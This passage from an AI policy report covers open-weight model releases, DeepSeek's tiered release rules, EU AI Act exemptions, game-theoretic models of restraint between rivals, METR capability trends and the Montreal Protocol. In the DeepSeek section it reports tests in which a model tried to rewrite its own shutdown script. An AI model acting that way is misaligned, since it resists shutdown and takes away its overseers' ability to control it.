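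Open developers' lag limits how long closed developers can usefully slow down by themselves. If open developers are five months behind and keep their pace, they will catch up five months into a pause. A single wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, would end before then, but two waits of 75 days would take the full five months. Open developers might take longer to catch up if they depend on distilling closed models.

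Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). In the West, Meta, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have also published weights. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, so an American company's release helped its future competitors get started.

Chinese companies publish their models for practical reasons. Webster explains that open releases attract investors and staff, and that companies short of chips struggle to serve many users while training their next model. If others run the model on their own machines, the company needs fewer chips to serve them. Alibaba may also win customers for its cloud business. Beijing gains influence abroad, and cheap models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices.

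### Has China changed its mind?

Beijing has moved towards placing conditions on open AI releases in 2026, but it has not stopped them. In July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Later that month, Xi gave a speech calling for open source and openness, but also for security and control. Webster reads the speech as evidence that China has not settled how to balance these aims.

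He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the Chinese state already watches the domestic internet closely and running the best models takes expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, so they presumably found the risks acceptable.

In October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts services that foreigners use through a website or app. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain.

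Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and abroad. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the rules would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data". Both rules protect Chinese secrets more than foreign users, since they could allow a dangerous model trained on public data while stopping a harmless one. But the ministry also wants to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own, and officials could refuse a release at registration.

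DeepSeek published its own rules on 3 December. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the rules sort models into three tiers separately for each type of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, and loss of control.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
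|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open model, but below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, mitigation and approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the best closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

DeepSeek will test models it is considering for open release without the filters it uses on its own website, since downloaded copies won't have them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) reports that when the research organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without those filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

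The policy is a serious step for a company that gains so much from publishing, but DeepSeek still judges its own models. The ethics committee that approves releases in the upper tiers draws its members from the company's management and teams, and invites outside experts when necessary (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin.

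The comparison with other models also creates a weakness. If any developer publishes a stronger model, more of DeepSeek's models fall into the lowest tier. The rule makes sense for one company, because withholding a weaker model adds little safety when a stronger one is available. But if every developer follows it, the least cautious one sets the standard for all. An agreement would need some fixed limits, such as a ban on publishing any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

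### Where Europe's exemption ends

The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open general-purpose models. A developer qualifies if it publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

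The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold Sacks criticised in the American bill. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering, even if they publish the weights.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude models whose licence restricts commercial use, requires payment or limits the number of users. Llama would not qualify, although Meta calls it open source, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission.

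People who modify a model are harder to cover. Under the guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that the original took. For a model at the threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost several million dollars, whereas Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove a model's safeguards. Someone who does this will therefore seldom count as the model's developer, though they may still face punishment under other laws for what they do with it.

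The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model. If the model's weights are open, that would remove the official download but not the copies people have already made. The EU's code of practice takes this limit into account. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning those who build on the model.

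### The case for openness

An agreement that banned open weights outright would make it much harder for outsiders to examine AI models, since they can study an open one without the developer's permission. DeepSeek's R1, for example, let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company providing access to a closed model can watch what auditors do and cut them off, and that auditors often can't confirm they are testing the version the public uses. A government can also test a rival state's open model without negotiating an inspection.

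Open models also reach people whom the largest companies serve poorly. More than 3,000 contributors helped build Cohere's Aya models, which cover 101 languages. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to a supplier. Security teams can do the same with confidential code, so publishing models helps defenders as well as attackers.

The strongest argument for open weights is political. If only a few companies control the best models, they and their governments can decide who uses them and on what terms. A supplier can raise its prices, and a government can block exports, but a user who already has the weights can keep running them. Released weights can't be recalled, which makes a dangerous release hard to deal with but also protects users from depending on those companies and governments.

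Countries without a leading AI company have the most to lose from a ban on open models. Many of them would lose more than they gained by joining an agreement between the United States and China to keep advanced models closed, because they would give up a technology they can control and get only a share of the added safety. The signatories could offer guaranteed access to hosted models as compensation, but users could lose that access in a dispute.

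Tan and colleagues support open-source AI but doubt that it can disperse power by itself. Few organisations can afford to train a large model, and many users can't afford to run one. Companies such as Meta can stop publishing models at any time, so users still depend on them for the next one. Outsiders can also learn little about the training data from published weights, which limits what they can check. Tan and colleagues want public institutions to pay for computing power and maintain models, which would reduce users' dependence on companies.

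Whether these arguments outweigh the danger depends on how much harm a release adds. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should compare an open model with what people can already do using the internet or closed models. By that standard, publishing a model that writes better phishing emails may change little, because criminals have other tools. But a model that let a novice make a dangerous virus could kill many people, and outside scrutiny couldn't undo its release. The benefits justify openness for most models, but the few that could cause such harm still need a limit. Özcan and colleagues reach a similar position and propose that developers earn the right to publish by showing that their models are safe.

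### Where obligations could attach

Since nobody can sign for every user, an agreement has to work through organisations that control something users need.

| Organisation | What it could do | How others could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a large model | Test it before release and withhold it if necessary | Train a similar model in a country outside the agreement |
| Supplier of computing power for training | Require tests as a condition of access | Use their own chips |
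| Hosting platform | Ask for test results and remove dangerous models | Share files privately or use another platform |
| Cloud company | Check customers who run or modify very large models | Use their own chips or a smaller model |

An agreement on open-source AI would best start with developers. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, so few organisations can do it, and most of them are companies that answer to a board and a government. Developers also decide whether to release the model, and only that decision can prevent the release altogether.

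Regulating hosting platforms would only partly limit the spread of unsafe models. Hugging Face had almost two million models in 2025, but 1 per cent of them accounted for 99 per cent of downloads. It could therefore cover nearly all its downloads by checking about 20,000 models, which would help ordinary users avoid unsafe versions. But a criminal needs only one copy, and if Hugging Face removed a model, people could still share it through another platform, such as China's ModelScope.

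Computing power offers some control over a model after release, because the weights are useless without chips to run them. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Many users rent this hardware, so cloud companies could look for signs of serious misuse. But these checks would expose customers' private work and miss anyone who owns enough chips.

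A promise not to publish certain weights is easier to check than a promise to slow down training. Governments can't easily see a secret training run, but everyone can see a public release, and testers can download the model the same day. A release can't be reversed, however, so the penalty has to deter it in advance. China could use its export registration for this purpose. The United States has no comparable system for open weights, and in the summer its technology companies lobbied to protect open-source AI.

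Such an agreement would also get harder to keep as training became cheaper and more developers could build a dangerous model. If the number of these developers rose from 10 to 20, each would have to be 97.5 per cent reliable, instead of 95 per cent, to keep the chance that all of them show restraint at 60 per cent.

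## What do different time horizons do to cooperation?

Different time horizons make restraint harder to sustain when it depends on fear of retaliation, because the party that cares least about the future breaks the agreement first. They can also make a bargain easier to reach, since an impatient party wants its share early and a patient one can wait. But the bargain is safe only if the impatient party has no reason to cheat after taking its share.

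### How much patience restraint needs

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields a higher payoff whatever the rival does. If the two rivals meet repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose both promise to hold back until one races, and to race forever after. Whether they keep the promise depends on their discount factor, δ. At a δ of 0.9, for example, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now.

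Economists label the payoffs T for the temptation to race alone, R for the reward of mutual restraint, and P for the punishment of mutual racing. In the earlier table these were 5, 3 and 1, and a player who held back alone got 0. A player who always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who races gets T once and P in every later round. Holding back is at least as good if

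R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, each player's discount factor must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, for cooperation to last, so the outcome depends on the less patient player. If one player has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the second will race even though their average is well above 0.5. The first can foresee this, so it will race from the start.

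A round in this game lasts as long as a breach goes unanswered. With the same payoffs, the condition therefore gives a time limit for catching cheats.

| Value of a payoff next year compared with this year | Longest time a breach can go unanswered |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 years |
| 0.75 | 2.4 years |
| 0.6 | 16 months |
| 0.45 | 10 months |
| 0.3 | 7 months |

Even a very impatient party can keep an agreement if its partners would discover a breach and respond within a few months. The slower the verification, the more patient the parties need to be.

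A discount factor high enough to sustain cooperation does not guarantee it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. By their seventh game, participants cooperated in the first round 14 per cent of the time when the discount factor was too low to sustain cooperation and 49 per cent when it was high enough.

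One reason is that a player who holds back risks being the only one to do so. With the payoffs used here, a player with a discount factor of 0.9 should take that risk if there is at least a 6 per cent chance that the other player will also hold back for as long as the first does. For a player with a discount factor of 0.55, the chance has to be at least 69 per cent. Both players meet the condition, but the less patient one needs to be much more confident that the other will hold back. In the pooled data, people cooperated more when the game required less trust of this kind.

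In these experiments, the discount factor was usually the probability that the game would continue, so they did not test people's own patience. Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, tested patience more directly by paying participants for successive rounds at weekly or monthly intervals. Participants paid weekly cooperated more than those paid monthly. People also cooperated more when the first payment came later, which suggests that the appeal of immediate money had reduced cooperation. But Kim's participants made all their decisions at once, whereas a government that agrees today to a rule starting in two years can change its mind when the date arrives.

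### A leader who may lose office

Suppose a leader has a discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance of losing office before the next round. If the leader cares only about what happens while in office, the next round is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times as much as the present one. That is below 0.5, so the leader races.

A leader who also cares how the country fares after their term would race too if any successor was sure to drop the agreement. The agreement would then have only an even chance of lasting another round, and the effective discount factor would again be 0.45. If successors always kept the agreement, the factor would return to 0.9. If a successor keeps it with probability s, the agreement survives another round with probability 0.5 + 0.5s. The leader will hold back once s reaches one in nine, so successors don't have to be very reliable.

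Doubt about whether a successor will keep an agreement also affects the other side. A foreign ruler who expects to stay in power for decades, and whose discount factor is also 0.9, gains nothing from the agreement once the other country abandons it, so that ruler's effective factor is 0.45 too. Policy reversals after elections can therefore make both countries race, even though only one holds elections.

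A fixed limit on a leader's time in office can also weaken cooperation. American presidents can't win a third election, so in a second term everyone knows when they will leave. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that when people in laboratory games know which round is the last, cooperation tends to collapse near the end. The same could happen in a president's final months if cooperation rests on that president's promise alone. A treaty or law that successors would find hard to abandon would help, because the game would no longer end with the presidency.

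### Trading early gains for later ones

Differences in patience can harm cooperation, but they can also give players something to trade, as Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*. If one player cares mostly about the present and the other mostly about the future, the first can take more now and the second more later, much as a borrower and a lender do. Together they can achieve average payoffs that no pair of equally patient players could reach.

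But Lehrer and Pauzner also found that many of these trades break down, however patient the players are. An example from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, helps to explain why. Their prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs:

| What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Only player 1 defects | 9 | 0 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0 | 7 |
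| Both defect | 4 | 2 |

If player 2 is much more patient, player 1 could in principle defect alone for a while and player 2 could defect alone forever after. Player 1 would value this plan at almost 9 a round and player 2 at almost 7, so both would get nearly their best possible result. But in the second phase player 1 would get 0 a round when it could get at least 4 by defecting, so it would abandon the plan. Player 2 would foresee this and never go along with it.

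The later phase must therefore give player 1 at least 4 a round, which limits player 2 to at most 5.4. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that the players can sustain average payoffs close to 9 for player 1 and 5.4 for player 2 if both are patient enough and player 2 is sufficiently more patient than player 1. That is still far better than equally patient players could do, since giving player 1 almost 9 would leave player 2 with almost nothing.

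### An experiment on unequal patience

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people make such trades. They had 204 participants at Princeton play in pairs. In each round, a pair could coordinate on either of two outcomes. One gave the first player 6 points and the second 1, and the other did the reverse. If they failed to coordinate, both got 0. Before each game, the players could send each other messages.

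After every round, each player's game continued with a fixed probability, which served as that player's discount factor. Players did not learn immediately when their game had ended, so they kept choosing for at least 12 rounds, but choices made after the end earned nothing. Each person played ten games with changing partners, and the results below come from the last five.

| Discount factors | Participants | Failed to coordinate in the first round | Failed at least once in 12 rounds | Took turns throughout | Traded early for later payoffs |
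|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 42 | 14.0% | 21.2% | 53% | 19% |
| 90% and 90% | 46 | 1.7% | 8.2% | 91% | 0% |
| 40% and 30% | 56 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 39% | 22% |
| 90% and 30% | 60 | 1.8% | 4.9% | 1% | 93% |

Two equally impatient players often clashed because both wanted the 6 points first. A small difference in patience gave players a way to decide who went first. When pairs with factors of 40 and 30 per cent agreed to take turns, they let the less patient player go first 85 per cent of the time. When the difference was large, almost every pair gave the 6 points to the impatient player for two or three rounds and to the patient player from then on.

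We can measure what the pairs with factors of 90 and 30 per cent gained by taking a weighted average of each player's payoffs over all rounds, so that 6 in every round counts as 6. If the impatient player takes 6 for two rounds and 1 afterwards, its average is 6(1 − 0.3²) + 1(0.3²), or about 5.55. The patient player gets 1 for two rounds and 6 afterwards, so its average is 1(1 − 0.9²) + 6(0.9²), or 5.05, which brings the total to 10.6. Two equally patient players can never get more than 7 between them, because each round has only 7 points to share and both weight the rounds the same way.

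| Rounds in which the impatient player gets 6 | Impatient player's average | Patient player's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 5.05 | 10.60 |
| 3 | 5.87 | 4.65 | 10.51 |

Two rounds give the highest total, but 69 per cent of these pairs agreed on three, which lowered their total by less than 1 per cent. Even with three rounds, each player did better than by taking turns, which would have given the impatient player 4.85 and the patient one 3.37.

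The results are weaker evidence that a small difference helps. A small difference halved failures in the first round of the last five games, but had almost no such effect across all ten games (Agranov and colleagues 2024, online appendix). It also did not make pairs more likely to get through 12 rounds without a failure. The pairs with factors of 90 and 30 per cent did much better than two impatient players, but not significantly better than two patient ones. They may have coordinated well partly because one of them was patient, and there was no group of equally patient players with the same average patience to compare them with.

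Keeping their word was also unusually easy for the impatient players, because by the fourth round there was less than a 3 per cent chance that their choices still earned them anything. A government that accepted worse terms later in return for better ones now would eventually have to live with the worse terms, and a new leader might see only the disadvantages.

### Why the trade is riskier with restraint

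The players in Princeton faced a coordination game. When it was the patient player's turn to get 6, the impatient player got 1 for going along and 0 for refusing. A player could still refuse, hoping to force better terms, but would lose points in the meantime. Two governments are in a similar position if each prefers its own format for reporting AI incidents but would rather share one than use two. They could safely let the less patient government choose the first version and the other choose a later one.

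In a prisoner's dilemma, an impatient player can gain by accepting a concession now and then breaking its promise to cooperate. Suppose a patient state lets an impatient one race for two years, on condition that both then hold back for good. After two years, the impatient state still gets 5 for racing and 3 for holding back, and it still cares little about retaliation, so it will go on racing. *Equilibrium Restoration in a Class of Tolerant Strategies* (Balanquit, 2011) proves that a single early concession followed by lasting cooperation can never work with a player this impatient. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a lagging firm can catch up before both slow down only because both are then willing to keep pacing.

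Repeated concessions can sustain cooperation between a patient player and an impatient one. In Balanquit's example, the patient player lets the impatient one defect in every odd round, provided that the impatient player cooperates in every even round. The next concession always comes soon enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the impatient player. Applying his method to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives a stable agreement if the impatient player's discount factor is between about 0.37 and 0.5 and the patient player's is at least 0.84.

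A leader with a factor of 0.45 who would break an equal agreement could therefore keep this unequal one with a partner at 0.9, if successors would keep it too. The leader's average payoff would be about 4.4 and the partner's about 1.4, compared with 1 each if both raced. The partner gains something, but far less than the leader, because the terms must satisfy the leader's impatience. The partner's public may also object to holding back while the rival races every other year.

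These calculations assume that retaliation can cancel the advantage from a breach, but with AI it may come too late. Suppose a side that races for one round while the other holds back has a chance w of securing a payoff of 5 in every later round, and that otherwise both sides race from then on and get 1 per round. Restraint then requires a discount factor of at least 2/(4 − 4w).

| Chance that a breach brings a lasting lead | Discount factor needed for restraint |
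|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.83 |
| 50% or more | No amount of patience is enough |

A patient actor cares more than an impatient one about retaliation, but also about a lasting lead. If breaking an agreement is likely enough to secure that lead, patience makes breaking it more attractive. A long time horizon favours restraint only when cheats can expect to lose what they gained, or when racing carries a serious risk of disaster.

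### Who takes the long view?

There is good evidence that voters encourage elected politicians to look no further than the next election. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation, although they estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. AI safety resembles disaster preparation because voters see nothing happen when it succeeds.

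Democracies can commit themselves for decades when a law spreads the cost over time. In 1983 the US Congress raised the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67. The full increase applies only to people born in 1960 or later, the oldest of whom reach 67 in 2027. Seven presidents have held office since Congress passed the law, and it still stands. Most of the politicians who voted for it knew they would be out of office before voters felt its full effect. That made it easier to pass, and later politicians would have had to find the money to reverse it.

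Only some autocrats think in decades. Mancur Olson compared a secure autocrat to a bandit who settles down and protects the people he robs so that he can tax them for longer. An autocrat who may soon fall has more reason to take everything at once. In a 1996 study with Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer and Stephen Knack, Olson found that autocracies protected property and contracts better the longer their ruler had held power. But respecting property may also help rulers stay in power, so the study doesn't establish which causes which.

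China publishes long-term plans and often pursues them. Its 2017 plan for AI set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Planning that far ahead to win a race doesn't imply restraint. China can also change course abruptly. It defended strict Covid controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in late 2022. No rule fixes when Xi Jinping must leave office, so foreign governments can't tell how long he will be there to keep his promises.

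Critics of listed companies say that quarterly earnings reports make managers short-sighted. When John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives in the early 2000s, 78 per cent said that they would give up some long-term value to keep earnings smooth. The economist Steven Kaplan argued in 2018 that critics had made this complaint for decades while American corporate profits stayed high, which is hard to explain if companies had been neglecting the future.

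Anthropic's share offering of 19 November 2026 supports both sides. The company sold about $81 billion of shares and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors who cared only about the next quarter would not have paid that much. But the shares fell below the offer price within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), and by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it. Managers considering a delay can now see investors' reactions in the daily share price.

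Even patient shareholders lose from a delay. If investors require a return of 10 per cent a year, pushing all of a company's profits back by one year reduces its value by about 9 per cent. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is nearly $160 billion. Shareholders who cared only about money would accept that loss if the delay removed at least a 9 per cent risk of losing everything. Their support for pacing therefore depends on how great they think the danger is, as well as how far ahead they look.

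In 2023, Anthropic announced an unusual safeguard: a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company would choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually most of them. This could protect a decision to delay from impatient shareholders, although a large enough majority of them could change the arrangement. It would first be seriously tested if the company were public and under pressure to match its competitors.

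Groups concerned with future generations have the longest horizons. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if one counts everyone who might ever live, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years. Someone who accepts this should favour pacing if it makes AI even slightly safer. But the same person might want to race if the first country to build a very powerful AI could shape the far future and the likely winner had terrible values. The stakes are enormous in both cases, so a long horizon alone doesn't favour either choice.

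Institutions set up for future generations can also be short-lived. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the office lapse after one term. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and downgraded the post to deputy ombudsman a few years later. Wales has kept the commissioner it established under a 2015 law. The commissioner opposed a motorway that the Welsh government cancelled in 2019, though the government also cited the cost. An office that can advise but not veto lasts only while elected politicians tolerate it, so it does less than its name suggests to make a government plan for the long term.

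### Impatience or a different forecast?

Two actors can be equally patient and still disagree about urgency because they expect powerful AI at different times. Suppose a safety rule costs 30 now and would prevent a loss of 50 when such AI arrives.

| Actor | Value of next year compared with this year | Expects powerful AI in | Value today of preventing the loss | Supports the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
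| A | 0.9 | 10 years | 17 | No |
| B | 0.8 | 2 years | 32 | Yes |

Actor A is more patient but opposes the rule because it thinks there is plenty of time, though an observer might accuse it of neglecting the future. Evidence that powerful AI was two years away would raise the value A places on the rule to about 41, and A would then support it. If A opposed the rule out of impatience, better forecasts would do little to change its position, and its partners would have to offer it benefits that arrive sooner.

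The evidence on timing changed quickly in 2026. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's "time horizon", which doesn't refer to how far ahead the model plans. METR (2026) had earlier found that the length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, task lengths grow about ten times in a year, compared with about 3.3 times at the older rate.

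The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the newer, faster rate of progress continues, they will reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in roughly nine months. At the older rate, they would take 18 months. A government that trusted the older trend would expect to have twice as long to prepare, even if it agreed with everyone else about what models can do today.

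The newer rate seems fairly reliable for the tasks METR measures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The time horizons themselves were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error of that size would move a forecast by only about four months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had tested stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

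The trend is harder to interpret for work that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised, and that a fuller understanding would need much more work. Someone who thinks research depends mainly on judgement can accept METR's doubling time and still expect powerful AI much later than someone who thinks it depends mainly on coding.

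Secrecy prevents outsiders from determining how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic and, according to Newsroom America, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government that can't see the evidence has to rely on METR's judgement or make its own guess.

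Even people who take the findings seriously draw different conclusions from them. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already met this threshold, and that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration simply compounded. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

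Expecting powerful AI sooner doesn't always favour cooperation. It makes safety more urgent, but it may also leave less time to retaliate against a rival who breaks a deal. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance each year that someone builds an AI powerful enough to end the contest. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 then has an effective factor of 0.54, just enough for restraint. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the factor falls to 0.45 and the player races. Rivals who come to expect an early end to the contest may therefore more readily agree that they need a deal but be less able to keep it.

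### Institutions that move at different speeds

Governments also differ in how long they need to carry out a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

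The delay could be an example of the change of mind that Kim's experiment did not allow for, in which governments accept a burden while it is distant and postpone it when it comes close. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, so keeping the original dates would have created confusion. Whatever the reason, companies that had prepared on time bore costs that slower competitors could postpone, and companies may prepare more slowly for the next deadline as a result.

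Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human, have been far slower. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

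Nine days later, an internal Pentagon memo set out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite American work on drones. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The table compares these periods with how much AI task lengths would grow if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.

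| Process | Time | Growth in AI task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon command, from the memo to the start of operations | 10 months | About 7 times |
| EU postponement for the first group of high-risk systems | 16 months | About 22 times |
| UN experts' work on a text | 2 years | About 100 times |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and METR's tasks are mostly about software, so they are weak evidence about weapons. A good rule also doesn't have to change every time models improve. A requirement that a human approve each attack would mean much the same if the model were 100 times more capable, although the human might find it harder to judge the model's advice. Slow procedures matter most for rules that name a particular ability or amount of computing power, because those rules can be out of date before they apply.

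The speeds differ partly because the Pentagon needs only its own government's authority to set up a command, whereas the Geneva talks proceed by consensus, so a single country can hold them up. A state that wants to build autonomous weapons loses nothing while the others negotiate. If both timetables hold, the American command will have been at work for about a year when the experts finish their text. By then it will have staff, contracts and plans that depend on the weapons, so the United States would give up more by accepting strict rules than it would today.

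## Which arrangements suit actors that differ?

Arrangements among parties that differ have worked best when each kind of party got terms that suited it. The strongest example is the ozone treaty, which gave poor countries more time and paid their costs. But that treaty had advantages that an agreement on frontier AI would lack, and every current proposal for AI leaves at least one important difference unresolved.

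### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Rich countries made and used most CFCs, while poor countries had caused little of the damage and wanted cheap refrigeration. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Every member of the UN has since joined. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

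The Montreal Protocol gave poor countries later deadlines. Under the text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting substances per person could delay its cuts by ten years. The treaty also makes these countries' compliance depend on money and technology from richer ones. If a country can't comply because this help has fallen short, it can notify the others, who may not begin proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem.

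The money comes from a fund set up in 1991. By the end of 2025 governments had pledged $5.1 billion to it, and it had approved projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The previous three-year package was just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to the IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. But in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but the treaty's own technical panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The package covers 41 to 57 per cent of that.

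The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members of the Montreal Protocol to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Each new member therefore made staying out more expensive for the remaining non-members. A non-member could keep trading if it proved that it followed the rules.

The main producers also came to support the treaty. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) shows that they did so before they had substitutes to sell, although many people assume otherwise. DuPont, a leading CFC maker, had stopped looking for most substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, during the negotiations. American producers expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so they would sell only if regulation forced customers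 to buy them. By 1988 companies were offering competitively priced substitutes for some uses.

As substitutes improved, the parties tightened the rules. The original Montreal Protocol called for rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and later decisions required them to stop by 1996. Two thirds of the parties can make such an adjustment if they include a majority of the rich countries and a majority of the poor ones. It binds all parties after six months, including those that voted against it.

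Unequal deadlines led to smuggling. Factories in poorer countries could legally make CFCs after rich countries had stopped, and smugglers brought them into the United States, where high taxes made legal supplies expensive. DeSombre cites industry estimates from the mid-1990s that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use came from the black market.

Air measurements can reveal some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, although countries reported almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The delay did limited harm because ozone-depleting gases build up over decades.

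### What AI lacks

| Feature of the ozone treaty | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Later deadlines for countries that are behind | Possible but riskier, since a country with extra time might build the dangerous system itself |
| A fund to cover costs | Possible, but the sums would be far larger |
| Trade limits on non-members | Partly available, because few companies can make advanced chips |
| Producers with a substitute to sell | Mostly missing |
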